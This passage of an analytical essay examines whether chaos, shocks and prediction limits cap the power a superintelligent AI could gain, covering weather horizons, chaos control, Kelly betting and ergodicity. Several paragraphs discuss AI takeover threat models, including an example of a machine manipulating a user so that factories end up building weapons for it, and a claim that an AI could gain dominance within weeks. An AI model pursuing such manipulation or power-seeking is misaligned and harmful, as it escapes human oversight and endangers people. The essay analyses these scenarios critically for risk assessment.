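The atmosphere is the best-studied chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson report that after about 10 days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on a place's past weather. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) also puts the practical limit of forecasting at around 10 days, and estimates that reducing the errors in the starting data to a tenth would extend that limit by up to 5 days. That corresponds to errors doubling roughly every day and a half.

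The formula for $T$ may even give too long a horizon here, because it assumes that small errors grow no faster than large ones. In the atmosphere, an error in the position of a thundercloud grows within hours, while an error in the position of a storm system takes days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that a system like this can have a horizon that no amount of precision will extend. Suppose an error takes 4 days to spread from weather patterns 1,000 km across to patterns twice as large, and that this time is multiplied by 0.63 each time the scale is halved. The times are then 4 days, 2.5 days, 1.6 days and so on, and their sum stays below 11 days, so an error reaches patterns 2,000 km across within that time however small the scale at which it starts.

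Machine-learning weather models, which learn from decades of records instead of solving the equations of physics, have improved forecasts within this horizon. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compared GenCast, one of these models, with the leading physics-based system. Both produce a range of possible forecasts for up to 15 days, and GenCast did better on 97 percent of 1,320 measures.

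In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) examined whether weather can be predicted further ahead than previously thought. They searched for the starting conditions that would have made an earlier model, GraphCast, produce forecasts for 2020 that matched the weather that followed. With those conditions, GraphCast's error at 10 days was 86 percent lower on average, and its forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

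Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search used the later weather. The search also compensated for some of GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent. Models of this kind may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that weather has no horizon. The experiment suggests that better starting data could help more than meteorologists expected, but it does not establish a horizon of 30 days.

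Predicting slightly further ahead can still make a large difference. If a city needs three days to evacuate, extending reliable hurricane forecasts from two days ahead to four gives most of its people time to escape. As with the farmer's crops, the value of better forecasting depends on whether it crosses a threshold that matters to some decision. An agent that can predict two days further ahead than its rivals may gain an advantage even though none of them can predict a month ahead.

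### From unpredictability to limited power

Several writers have argued from limits like these that extra intelligence brings only limited power. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) discusses two of them, Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016). In the passage Sotala quotes, Lawrence argues that the work of simulating a complicated world exactly grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. A simplified model avoids that work, but its errors accumulate. Past a certain time, uncertainty dominates and more computing power no longer helps.

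Lawrence's argument covers more than chaos. Chess has no measurement error and no sensitive physics, yet nobody can examine every line of play to the end. More computing power helps a chess player look further ahead, but each extra move takes many times as much computation as the one before. In the pinball example, by contrast, the calculation is easy but information about the ball is missing.

Heninger and Johnson base their version on chaos alone. They imagine a superintelligence whose memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. To plan, it has to predict the results of each possible action. If its plan depends on a chaotic system, it will always have some uncertainty about that system, and that uncertainty will grow exponentially. It therefore can't predict the details beyond some horizon, and extra intelligence is much less useful there. They compare three games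 in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. In chess, computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

Chaos is a strong objection to stories in which a powerful AI gets what it wants by setting off a long chain of events. In an example from AI Impacts, a machine says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the machine. This plan needs accurate predictions of many steps, each depending on the details of the one before, and it would fail as soon as one of those details passed through a chaotic process.

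Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes human behaviour partly unpredictable. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and errors in a simulation of them can become large in less than a second. But neurons can also behave regularly, and nobody knows how much of the chaos affects what people do. Some behaviour can also be predicted without knowing anything about neurons, as when a baker's neighbours predict that she will open at seven tomorrow.

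Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of a chaotic system may be quite predictable even when its details are not, as the baker illustrates. Nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land, but the casino can make money because it knows how often the ball will land on red. Our farmer only needs to know whether the season is likely to be wet, so a forecaster can help her by giving well-calibrated probabilities for the season, even if he can't predict the weather on a particular afternoon.

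The statistics of a chaotic system are not always predictable. The system may be non-stationary, meaning its long-run averages change unpredictably. A casino could not rely on its usual winnings if its wheels changed their odds at random times. The system may also be multistable, with several patterns of behaviour and no reliable way to tell which one it will settle into. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find patterns in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover most of the information that chaos has destroyed.

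The argument therefore shows that there are ceilings, but not that people are close to them. Sotala makes this point about Lawrence, and Heninger and Johnson largely agree. They think many things that people find hard to predict are not inherently unpredictable. They also doubt Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's conclusion that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at long-term strategy.

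### Planning again after each observation

Sotala's main reply is that a capable agent doesn't need a master plan. A chess expert wins by responding to each position better than her opponent does, not by working out a winning strategy before the first move. Sotala draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts such as firefighters, who usually recognise the kind of situation they are in and know at once what to do. When they don't, they imagine how a few possible actions would turn out. Sotala argues that an AI could run much larger simulations of this kind, learn faster from new situations, and react before its human opponents could.

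The formula for the prediction horizon shows why new observations help so much. Each one replaces an error that has been growing with a small one. Suppose a player could nudge the pinball while it bounces between the disks. If she measures its position to within a millimetre, her error is 5 mm after one bounce and 2.5 cm after two, so she has to measure and correct after every bounce. If she measures to within a micrometre, her error is only 1.6 cm after six bounces, so she can correct one bounce in six. Either way, she could keep the ball in play indefinitely without predicting more than six bounces ahead.

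She also has to be fast. At a metre per second, the ball crosses a 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second. A person who takes a fifth of a second to react is acting on information that is four bounces old, and in four bounces an error grows 625-fold. To keep the error below 2 cm, she would have to measure the ball's position to within 32 micrometres. A machine that reacts within one bounce could control the ball equally well by measuring to within 4 mm, so faster reactions can make up for less precise measurement.

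Adaptation works when an agent can still easily change its decision, but it doesn't help with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to build a dam. An ordinary pinball player can't touch the ball while it is among the disks, so speed and precision are useless to her then. Once a farmer has planted, she can see the weather changing but can't swap one crop for another.

It also depends on feedback. Sotala cites research by James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experience makes people more accurate with those in which it does not. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. An agent adapting to events in politics or war would often be in the analysts' position, even if it could think much faster than they do.

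Sotala concludes that limits on prediction don't meaningfully cap what AI could do in practice, and that an AI could still plausibly gain a dominant position within days or weeks. The argument from adaptation supports the first claim better than the second. It explains how an agent can succeed without seeing far ahead, but not how quickly the agent could get the sensors and access it needs to adapt. Chess players have both from the start, since they can see the whole board and are allowed to move their pieces.

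### Steering with small pushes

Sensitive dependence can also help an agent, because it makes small actions have large effects. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke explained how to stabilise a chaotic system with tiny adjustments. Their method uses the infinitely many regular cycles that chaotic motion passes close to. The system could repeat any of these for ever, but they are all unstable, so the slightest deviation drives it off the cycle.

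The controller first chooses a cycle that suits her purpose. From records of the system's past behaviour, she estimates where the cycle lies, how quickly deviations from it grow, and how the system responds when she changes some setting slightly. She then waits until the system comes close to the cycle by itself and changes the setting just enough to cancel the deviation. If the system has several variables, she needs to cancel only the part of the deviation that would grow, since the rest dies away on its own. She measures and corrects again each time round the cycle.

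Consider an insect population in which each generation depends on the last. Let $x_n$ be the population in generation $n$ as a share of the largest possible one, and let $r$ be the breeding rate:

$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

When $r=3.9$, the population jumps irregularly between roughly 10 and 97 percent of the maximum. But if it were exactly $x^*=1-1/r$, or about 0.744, it would stay there, which is the simplest possible cycle because it repeats every generation. A small deviation $d_n$ from $x^*$ becomes about $-1.9\,d_n$ in the next generation, so it nearly doubles and changes sign.

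Suppose a manager can alter the breeding rate slightly by providing more or less food. Raising $r$ by $\Delta r$ adds about $0.19\,\Delta r$ to the next generation. She can cancel the deviation by choosing

$$\Delta r=\frac{1.9}{0.19}\,d_n=10\,d_n$$

If she can't change $r$ by more than 0.05, she has to wait until the population is within 0.005 of $x^*$, which will typically take about a hundred generations. Suppose it is then 0.004 too high. If she does nothing, it will be 0.008 too low in the next generation and 0.014 too high in the one after. If she raises $r$ by 0.04, it will be only about 0.0001 too low in the next generation, and she can then hold it steady with even smaller changes. The population stays constant instead of swinging across almost its whole range, and she never has to change the breeding rate by much more than 1 percent or forecast more than one generation ahead.

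She does need accurate counts. If they are wrong by more than about 0.2 percent of the maximum population, she may add more deviation than she removes and lose control. She also has to keep counting. If she stopped when the deviation was 0.0001, the deviation would grow past 0.005 in about six generations, and she would have to wait for the population to come back. Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies here too. She can't keep removing uncertainty without new information, and here she needs at least $\log_2 1.9$, or about 0.93, bits per generation.

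The method has worked outside mathematical models. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used it to make a metal ribbon that was swaying chaotically in a magnetic field move in a regular pattern. This was an easy case, however, because the experimenters could observe the ribbon continuously and had complete control of the field.

An agent can also use sensitive dependence to send a system somewhere new with a small push. If the pinball player moves the ball by a micrometre, its position six bounces later changes by about 2 cm. If she knows where the ball is to within the width of an atom, her uncertainty after six bounces is still less than 2 micrometres, so she can choose where it will go. But if her measurements are off by a micrometre, she will change the ball's path without knowing where she has sent it. Small pushes give an agent control only if they are larger than its measurement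 errors.

Spacecraft navigators can meet this condition because they know the positions of the Earth and Moon very precisely and few other things disturb a spacecraft. NASA used small engine burns and five flybys of the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet, which it reached in 1985. A person trying to steer an economy or an election would have much poorer measurements. Small pushes are also easy to undo, because anyone else who watches the same system and reacts faster can cancel a push before it grows.

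### How much lookahead does control need?

Perhaps an agent can control a system well without seeing far ahead even when a long forecast is available. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied this question for systems that change according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$, $u_t$ is the controller's action, and $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. $A$ and $B$ describe how the current state and the action affect the next state. At each step the controller receives a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from the target and the square of the action. She knows $A$ and $B$, sees the current state, and has perfect forecasts of the next $k$ disturbances but no information about later ones.

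Yu and colleagues worked out the best policy and its loss when the disturbances are random, independent and zero on average. They found that the benefit of each further prediction falls exponentially with the number of predictions, $k$. When the state is a single number, the extra loss compared with perfect foresight is proportional to $F^{2k}$, where $F$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of the best control.

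For example, suppose a balancing robot's lean doubles every second unless its motor pushes back. Each second, a gust tilts the robot by a random amount with a variance of 1. The cost per second is the square of the lean plus the square of the push. Under the best control, about 38 percent of a lean remains after each second, so $F^2$ is about 0.15.

| Gusts the robot can foresee | Average cost per second |
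|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| All future gusts | 0.22 |

Foreseeing one gust gives the robot 85 percent of the benefit it could get from foreseeing every gust, and each further gust it foresees adds 85 percent of what is left. The robot gains almost nothing by looking more than three seconds ahead, even though an error in its lean grows a thousandfold in ten seconds. It has no reason to brace now for a gust ten seconds away, because it will have time to prepare later.

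Yu and colleagues also proved that over a task of $T$ steps, a controller needs to foresee only a number of disturbances proportional to $\log T$ at each step to keep its total extra cost below a fixed amount. If the robot always foresaw the next eight gusts, it could balance for a million seconds at a total cost less than one unit above that of a robot with perfect foresight. The controller can do this with model predictive control, a simple method that engineers already use. At every step it plans as if no disturbances will follow the ones it can foresee, takes the first action of the plan, and plans again.

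The robot needs little foresight because it can correct its lean quickly and easily. Suppose instead that gusts push a heavy barge off course by amounts that neither grow nor shrink by themselves, and that a correction carries a hundred times the penalty it did for the robot. About 90 percent of a deviation then remains after each step, and the barge's pilot has to foresee 12 gusts to remove 90 percent of the avoidable penalty. Long forecasts are worth more to agents that can only change course slowly.

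The theorem also depends on the controller always being able to recover. If the robot's motor could push by at most 1 unit, a lean of 1.1 would grow to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, even with the motor pushing back as hard as it could. A warning several seconds earlier could then make the difference between the robot falling and staying upright. Similarly, a hiker choosing between two valleys may need to know now whether one of them ends in a cliff five hours away. Yu and colleagues' model has no irreversible outcomes and no limits on the controller's strength. It also assumes that the controller knows exactly how the system works and has perfect forecasts of the next few disturbances, though real forecasts are seldom perfect.

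Where the theorem applies, it weakens the argument from chaos, because a short prediction horizon does the agent little harm. But it also weakens the case for superior prediction, because a robot that can foresee a thousand gusts has almost no advantage over a rival that can foresee three.

### Staying away from chaos

Good pinball players win by keeping the ball in parts of the machine where they know what it will do, rather than by trying to predict how it will bounce between the disks. AI Impacts describes how professionals catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to them. Choosing these shots takes a different kind of foresight, because the player has to recognize in advance that she won't be able to predict where the ball will be after 12 bounces.

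An agent can also make its surroundings more regular. Engineers put trains on rails, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. AI Impacts suggests that anything that makes plans, whatever its goals, will tend to reduce the chaos around it, because plans work better in a predictable world. This would help an agent get around many chaotic systems, but not all of them. Fluids such as the atmosphere are especially hard to constrain.

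Making surroundings more regular usually takes money and control over the place. A farmer can stop worrying about the rain if she builds a greenhouse, but she must own the land and pay for the glass. An agent that already has power can therefore make its future more predictable in ways that a clever newcomer without land or money can't.

The greenhouse also replaces rain forecasts. The farmer needs to know how greenhouses work, which is knowledge of what her actions cause, but once she has one, a better rain forecast doesn't help her. If a rival with worse forecasts builds a greenhouse too, chaos limits neither farmer's power, but better prediction no longer gives one an advantage over the other.

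Making a system simpler can also create new dangers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single kind of tree, which let them calculate how much timber each plot would yield. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second grew poorly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and mix of species that kept the soil healthy. The uniform rows were also more vulnerable to storms and pests.

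## What do unforeseen shocks do to accumulated advantages?

A shock has large effects and comes without usable warning from an agent's model, as storms and pests did for the German foresters. By contrast, if Kelly's gambler is right 55 percent of the time, he knows he will lose about 45 bets in 100 and sets his stake accordingly. Over many rounds, these ordinary wins and losses mostly cancel out. Shocks may not, because they are rare and large and can hit everything an agent owns at once.

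### A 90 percent loss once in a thousand rounds

Imagine a gambler who bets at even odds, always stakes the share of her capital that Kelly recommends, and keeps nine tenths of her money in one bank. In each round the bank has one chance in 1,000 of failing, and she has no way to tell when it will. A failure leaves her with a tenth of what she had, which costs her $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Averaged over all rounds, the cost is 0.0033 bits per round:

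$$G_{\text{net}}=G-\frac{\log_2 10}{1000}$$

| Chance of being right | Growth without the shock (bits per round) | Growth with it | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | −0.0030 | halves in about 330 rounds |
| 53.4% | 0.0033 | 0 | stays level |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 0.0039 | doubles in about 256 rounds |
| 60% | 0.0290 | 0.0257 | doubles in about 39 rounds |

The same risk of failure cancels the gains from a small edge but only slows the gains from a larger one. At 55 percent accuracy, the gambler needs about 460 rounds of typical growth to recover from a failure, and failures come about 1,000 rounds apart. At 51 percent she needs about 11,500 rounds, so she nearly always has another failure before she recovers.

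Her record may not show this. A run of 100 rounds has a 90 percent chance of containing no bank failure, and a run of 1,000 rounds has a 37 percent chance. Scoring her forecasts would not help much either. If one forecaster says every round that the bank cannot fail, and another correctly gives failure a probability of 0.001, their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.000001. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score and still be wrong about the event that determines what she ends up with.

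### Losing everything

If the bank holds all her money, a failure ends her betting for good. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no edge can make her long-run growth rate positive. Her chance of still having any money after $N$ rounds is $0.999^N$, which is 37 percent after 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Being right about the games 99 percent of the time instead of 51 percent makes her richer before the failure but doesn't change these chances.

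If she is right 55 percent of the time and stakes a tenth of her capital each round, her bets add 1 percent a round to her average wealth, and the risk of failure subtracts only 0.1 percent. The average therefore grows by about 0.9 percent a round for as long as she plays, even though she is almost certain to end up with nothing.

### Why average wealth misleads

Average and typical wealth can also diverge without any shocks. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) describes a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and reduces it by 40 percent on tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5 percent per toss. If everyone starts with \$100, the average after 100 tosses is about \$13,000, but the median is about 50 cents.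 Only 14 percent of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average over all possible outcomes. In this game, wealth is not ergodic, but its growth rate is. He argues that people should therefore maximise the growth rate, and that expected utility theory goes wrong by assuming ergodicity everywhere. On his view, someone may refuse the coin toss because she wants her wealth to grow, rather than because she is timid.

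Economists have objected strongly. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility theory applies even to a choice that a person makes only once, so it needs no assumption about averages over time. It can also explain why someone would refuse the coin toss, since a person whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would refuse it.

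They add an example in which maximising growth leads to a terrible choice. A person with \$10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with less than a cent. The second gives her a 9,999 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying her wealth by ten, but otherwise divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$, which leaves her with practically nothing. She has a better than 99.9 percent chance of ending up with \$10 million under the second process, yet the first has the higher average growth rate. This is because the growth rate gives enormous weight to a near-total loss, even a very unlikely one. That weighting suits an agent who will face the risk thousands of times, but an agent who will face it only three times may reasonably accept the risk.

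The two sides also disagree about an experiment in Copenhagen that Peters cites. The same people made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for fixed shares of their wealth. They were more cautious in the second set, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and his co-authors reply that gambles for shares of wealth are harder to assess, and that people tend to avoid risks they can't assess.

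The dispute has continued. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, complains that Peters's approach has produced few testable predictions and does not address ordinary problems such as how much to save for retirement. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard it as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. In a *Reply* to Ford and Kay, Peters and ten co-authors (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023) answered that this misunderstands the theory and that it has predicted people's choices in laboratory experiments where expected utility theory did not. Ford and Kay maintain in their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remains unanswered. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) applies Peters's ideas to game theory and makes a more modest claim, which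 most economists could probably accept, that nobody can choose sensibly between gambles without knowing how much the player owns and how the outcome will affect her later choices.

The arithmetic of the coin toss is undisputed. An agent that has to live on its own resources for many rounds should not judge its prospects by its average wealth across all possible outcomes. An agent that cared only about that average would stake everything in every round. Unless its forecasts were perfect, it would eventually lose everything, and better forecasts would only delay the loss.

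*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that when a process is not ergodic, learning from past data may fail to support forecasts of the future. It uses Peters's coin as an example, but this doesn't illustrate the point well. Anyone who has watched enough tosses knows the odds of the next one as well as possible, and can work out what will typically happen to a player's wealth. The conclusion is more convincing for processes whose odds change.

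### Betting too much

Peters's players also lose because they have to bet too much. A player who could bet a quarter of her wealth on each toss would typically gain 0.6 percent per toss. Betting half would typically let her break even, and betting all of it typically loses 5 percent per toss.

Toda's critique includes a formula that explains this pattern. An investor puts a share $\theta$ of her wealth into a risky asset with average return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, and the rest into a safe asset with return $r$. Her wealth grows at the rate

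$$r+(\mu-r)\theta-\tfrac12\sigma^2\theta^2$$

The risky asset's extra return raises growth in proportion to the stake, but its volatility lowers growth in proportion to the square of the stake. Growth is highest when the stake is $\theta=(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$. At twice that stake, the two effects cancel, and the investor's wealth grows no faster than if she had put everything into the safe asset.

Overconfident forecasters stake too much without knowing it. A gambler who is right 55 percent of the time but believes she is right 60 percent of the time will stake 20 percent of her capital instead of 10.

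| How often she believes she is right | Stake | Growth (bits per round) | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.0054 | doubles in about 185 rounds |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | 0.0072 | doubles in about 138 rounds |
| 57.5% | 15% | 0.0054 | doubles in about 185 rounds |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0002 | halves in about 5,000 rounds |
| 65% | 30% | −0.0234 | halves in about 43 rounds |

Believing she is right 60 percent of the time slows her growth by about 0.0074 bits per round, more than twice as much as the risky bank would. Like the bank's risk, the error can stay hidden for a long time. After 100 rounds, she will typically have been right 55 times instead of the 60 she expected, and she could easily blame the shortfall on bad luck.

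Like the farmer, a gambler needs to know how reliable her forecasts are, and an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate of the same size. A gambler who thinks she is right only half the time makes no bets and loses nothing, but one who overestimates her accuracy by ten percentage points is soon almost broke. Someone who is right only 51 percent of the time, and knows it, will eventually overtake the overconfident gambler.

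### A simulation of talent and luck

If shocks can cancel an advantage, the most powerful agents may be mainly the luckiest ones. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) explores this by simulating 1,000 people over 40-year working lives. Each person has a fixed talent between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and starts with 10 units of capital. The people stay at fixed points on a map while 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky, move around at random. Every six months, the program checks which events are close to someone. A lucky event doubles a person's capital with a probability equal to her talent, while an unlucky event halves it regardless of talent.

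In one typical run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61 and ended with 2,560 units. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than 1 unit. The largest fortune in 100 runs, 40,960 units, went to someone with a talent of 0.60, and the richest person had a talent above 0.8 in only 3 percent of runs. Pluchino and his co-authors conclude that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high levels of success.

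Only about 2.3 percent of the simulated people have a talent above 0.8, so that 3 percent is not as small as it sounds. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times and found that the winners' talents followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Comparing this curve with the one for the whole population shows that a person with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come first as a person with a talent of 0.6. Moderately talented people win more often because there are far more of them. The researchers make this point too, and they report that the most talented people ended with an average of 63 units, compared with 33 for people of average talent.

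The rules of the simulation also limit what talent can do. People meet an average of 1.35 lucky events and 1.66 unlucky ones in 40 years, far too few for an edge in talent to show reliably. Talent does not help them find more opportunities, or avoid or soften misfortunes. A person with talent $T$ gains an average of $T$ bits from a lucky event and loses 1 bit from an unlucky one. If she meets one of each, she loses $1-T$ bits on average, so even with a talent of 0.9 she needs more lucky events than unlucky ones to gain on average.

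Suppose instead that talented people could also avoid an unlucky event with probability $T$, as a merchant might by moving her stock before a flood. One lucky and one unlucky event would then together be worth $2T-1$ bits, or 0.2 bits for a talent of 0.6 and 0.6 bits for a talent of 0.8. The researchers ruled this out, so every misfortune in their simulation is a shock. The simulation shows what happens if nobody can foresee or prevent bad luck, but it isn't evidence that the real world is like that.

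In the simulation, a fifth of the people own 80 percent of the capital, as in Pareto's rule, but according to Robson, Samuelson and Steiner's *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, random growth generates extreme inequality by itself. The simulation does support the limited conclusion that a great fortune is weak evidence of great skill. The person who ended with 40,960 units doubled her capital 12 times. With a talent of 0.6, she had only a 0.2 percent chance of exploiting all 12 opportunities, while someone with a talent of 0.9 would have had a 28 percent chance. But few people get 12 such opportunities, and hardly any of those few are likely to be exceptionally talented.

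### Can forecasters deal with events that nobody foresaw?

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, argues in *The Black Swan* (2007) that rare events that almost nobody foresaw drive much of history, and that people afterwards invent explanations that make them look inevitable. If he is right, an agent that forecasts ordinary events well may gain little influence over what matters most. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a thought experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao might have been female, and the twentieth century would then surely have been very different, though nobody can say how.

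The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reply in *Superforecasting* (2015) that such events are historically important because of their consequences, which take time to unfold. Perhaps nobody could have forecast the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once they had happened, a good forecaster could estimate how likely the United States was to go to war in Afghanistan.

Their reply is consistent with Taleb's claim that the first blow comes without warning. They argue that the better forecaster has an advantage afterwards, provided that she still has resources and time to use them. Suppose an earthquake closes a port. A merchant who quickly works out which goods will run short can make a large profit, unless all her own goods were in the port. The gambler whose bank has failed gains nothing from forecasting what will happen next, because the damage is immediate and she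 has little left to bet with. A forecaster can therefore gain more after a shock if she kept more of her resources where it could not damage them.

### Reserves, smaller stakes and diversification

The gambler can protect herself without forecasting when the bank will fail, as long as she knows that it might. If she keeps only her next stake in the bank and the rest at home, a failure costs her no more than a lost bet. At 55 percent accuracy, her growth rate falls only from 0.0072 to 0.0071 bits per round.

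Her reserve costs her nothing because Kelly's rule already leaves 90 percent of her money idle. A farmer's grain grows only if she plants it. Suppose planted grain increases by a proportion $r$ in an ordinary year, a disaster destroys all of it with probability $p$, and stored grain is safe but does not grow. If she divides her grain afresh each year, her long-run growth is highest when she stores a share of

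$$p+\frac{p}{r}$$

With 5 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of disaster, she should store 21 percent of her grain. Her total supply then grows by about 2.3 percent a year in the long run. If better forecasts raised her growth in ordinary years to 10 percent, she would need to store only 11 percent. She also doesn't need to know the risk exactly. If the risk is really 2 percent and she still stores 21 percent, her supply grows by about 0.7 percent a year, whereas if she planted everything she would eventually lose it all.

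Smaller stakes protect an agent from its own mistakes. If a gambler is right 55 percent of the time and stakes 5 percent of her money on each bet, half of what Kelly recommends, her money grows three quarters as fast as it would at the full stake, with half the ups and downs. If the games change and her accuracy drops to 52.5 percent without her noticing, 5 percent becomes the stake Kelly recommends, while a gambler who still stakes 10 percent no longer grows her money. *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) reports that most gamblers who use Kelly's method stake only a fraction of the recommended amount because they consider the full amount too risky.

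Agents can also spread their resources. If the gambler divides the money in her risky bank among ten equally risky banks that fail independently, failures reduce her growth rate by about 0.0014 bits per round instead of 0.0033. Her money still doesn't grow if she is right only 51 percent of the time, because spreading it does not reduce her average loss. Spreading it doesn't help if one panic brings down all ten banks.

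Peters notes that average wealth does describe what happens when many people pool their resources and share the results. Even three players of his coin game can benefit from pooling. If each tosses their own coin and they divide their total wealth equally after every round, they typically gain 1.6 percent a round, whereas each would lose 5 percent a round alone.

### When being ready is better than sensing

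Living things use a form of diversification that biologists call bet-hedging. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) describes it as giving up some fitness in present conditions for more if conditions change. In some bacterial populations, for example, a few cells switch at random into a dormant state in which they barely grow but can survive antibiotics. The drawback, as *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* explains, is that some individuals are always badly suited to current conditions.

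Bacteria could instead sense an antibiotic and go dormant only when they need to. But they would have to maintain the sensor in every generation, even those that never meet an antibiotic. The better strategy depends largely on how often conditions change.

Suppose that an antibiotic arrives in any given generation with probability $p$ and kills every active cell, and that dormant cells leave no descendants in an ordinary generation. Like the desert plants, a population without a sensor does best by matching its proportions to the probabilities, so a share $p$ of its cells should go dormant at random. Compared with a population that always knows what is coming, it then loses as many bits of growth per generation as there are bits of entropy in its environment. A sensor is worth having only if it costs less than this. Consider a perfect sensor that costs 0.02 bits per generation, or about 1.4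 percent of offspring:

| How often the antibiotic comes | Cost of random dormancy (bits per generation) | Cost of the sensor | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 generations | 0.081 | 0.02 | Sensing |
| Once in 1,000 generations | 0.011 | 0.02 | Random dormancy |
| Once in 10,000 generations | 0.0015 | 0.02 | Random dormancy |

Foresight is therefore worth less per generation when the danger is rarer, even if the danger is just as deadly. A sensor is also worth less if cells respond to it slowly, since the antibiotic may kill them before they change.

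The random strategy still depends on information about the environment, because the share of dormant cells has to match how often antibiotics come. Natural selection can supply this information over many generations without any cell sensing anything. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) cites evidence that bacterial dormancy is tuned to the pattern of environmental change. It also notes that many biologists do not accept long-run growth as a measure of fitness in changing environments, an objection similar to the one economists make to Peters.

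When signals usually precede a change but are sometimes wrong, organisms may do best with a strategy between these two, in which each individual responds to a signal only with some probability. *A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments* (Cheong, Tan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which some kinds of environmental randomness make natural selection favour less accurate sensors.

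Bet-hedging preserves a population but sacrifices many of its members. Rivoire and Leibler point out that the dollars in a portfolio correspond to the individuals in a population, so an investor can hedge in the same way by spreading her money across investments. But a merchant whose entire wealth is one ship can't do this, because she can't split the ship between routes.

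## Does better prediction help against other agents?

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. Suppose the matcher can predict her opponent's choice 60 percent of the time. She then wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, for an average gain of 0.2 units a round. If each player starts with 10 units, her odds of eventually taking all 20 are about 58 to 1.

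Her opponent can remove her advantage by tossing his coin instead of choosing a side. Nobody can then predict him more than half the time, so her average gain falls to zero. Unlike a storm, people can change what they do if they suspect that someone is predicting them.

### Predictability as a weakness

The matcher makes money from a pattern in her opponent's choices. If he shows heads 60 percent of the time and has no other habits, she does best by always showing heads. But then she is completely predictable, and an opponent who notices can win every round by showing tails. A player who tosses a coin avoids this risk but gives up any chance of profiting from a weak opponent.

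*more on predicting agents*, a forum post, suggests that an agent could have a decisive advantage over a rival if it can predict the rival and the rival can't predict it. A commenter objects that by this standard nothing is smarter than a random number generator. Another points out that an agent without true randomness can compute numbers that look random and that its rivals would struggle to reproduce. In matching pennies, a player with no forecasting ability can avoid losing on average, even to the best forecaster, by choosing heads or tails at random.

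The opponent first has to realise that he needs protection. Suppose he becomes suspicious when the matcher's lead is twice the standard deviation that luck alone would produce. If she is right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, that takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, by which time she has won

$$2\varepsilon\times\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

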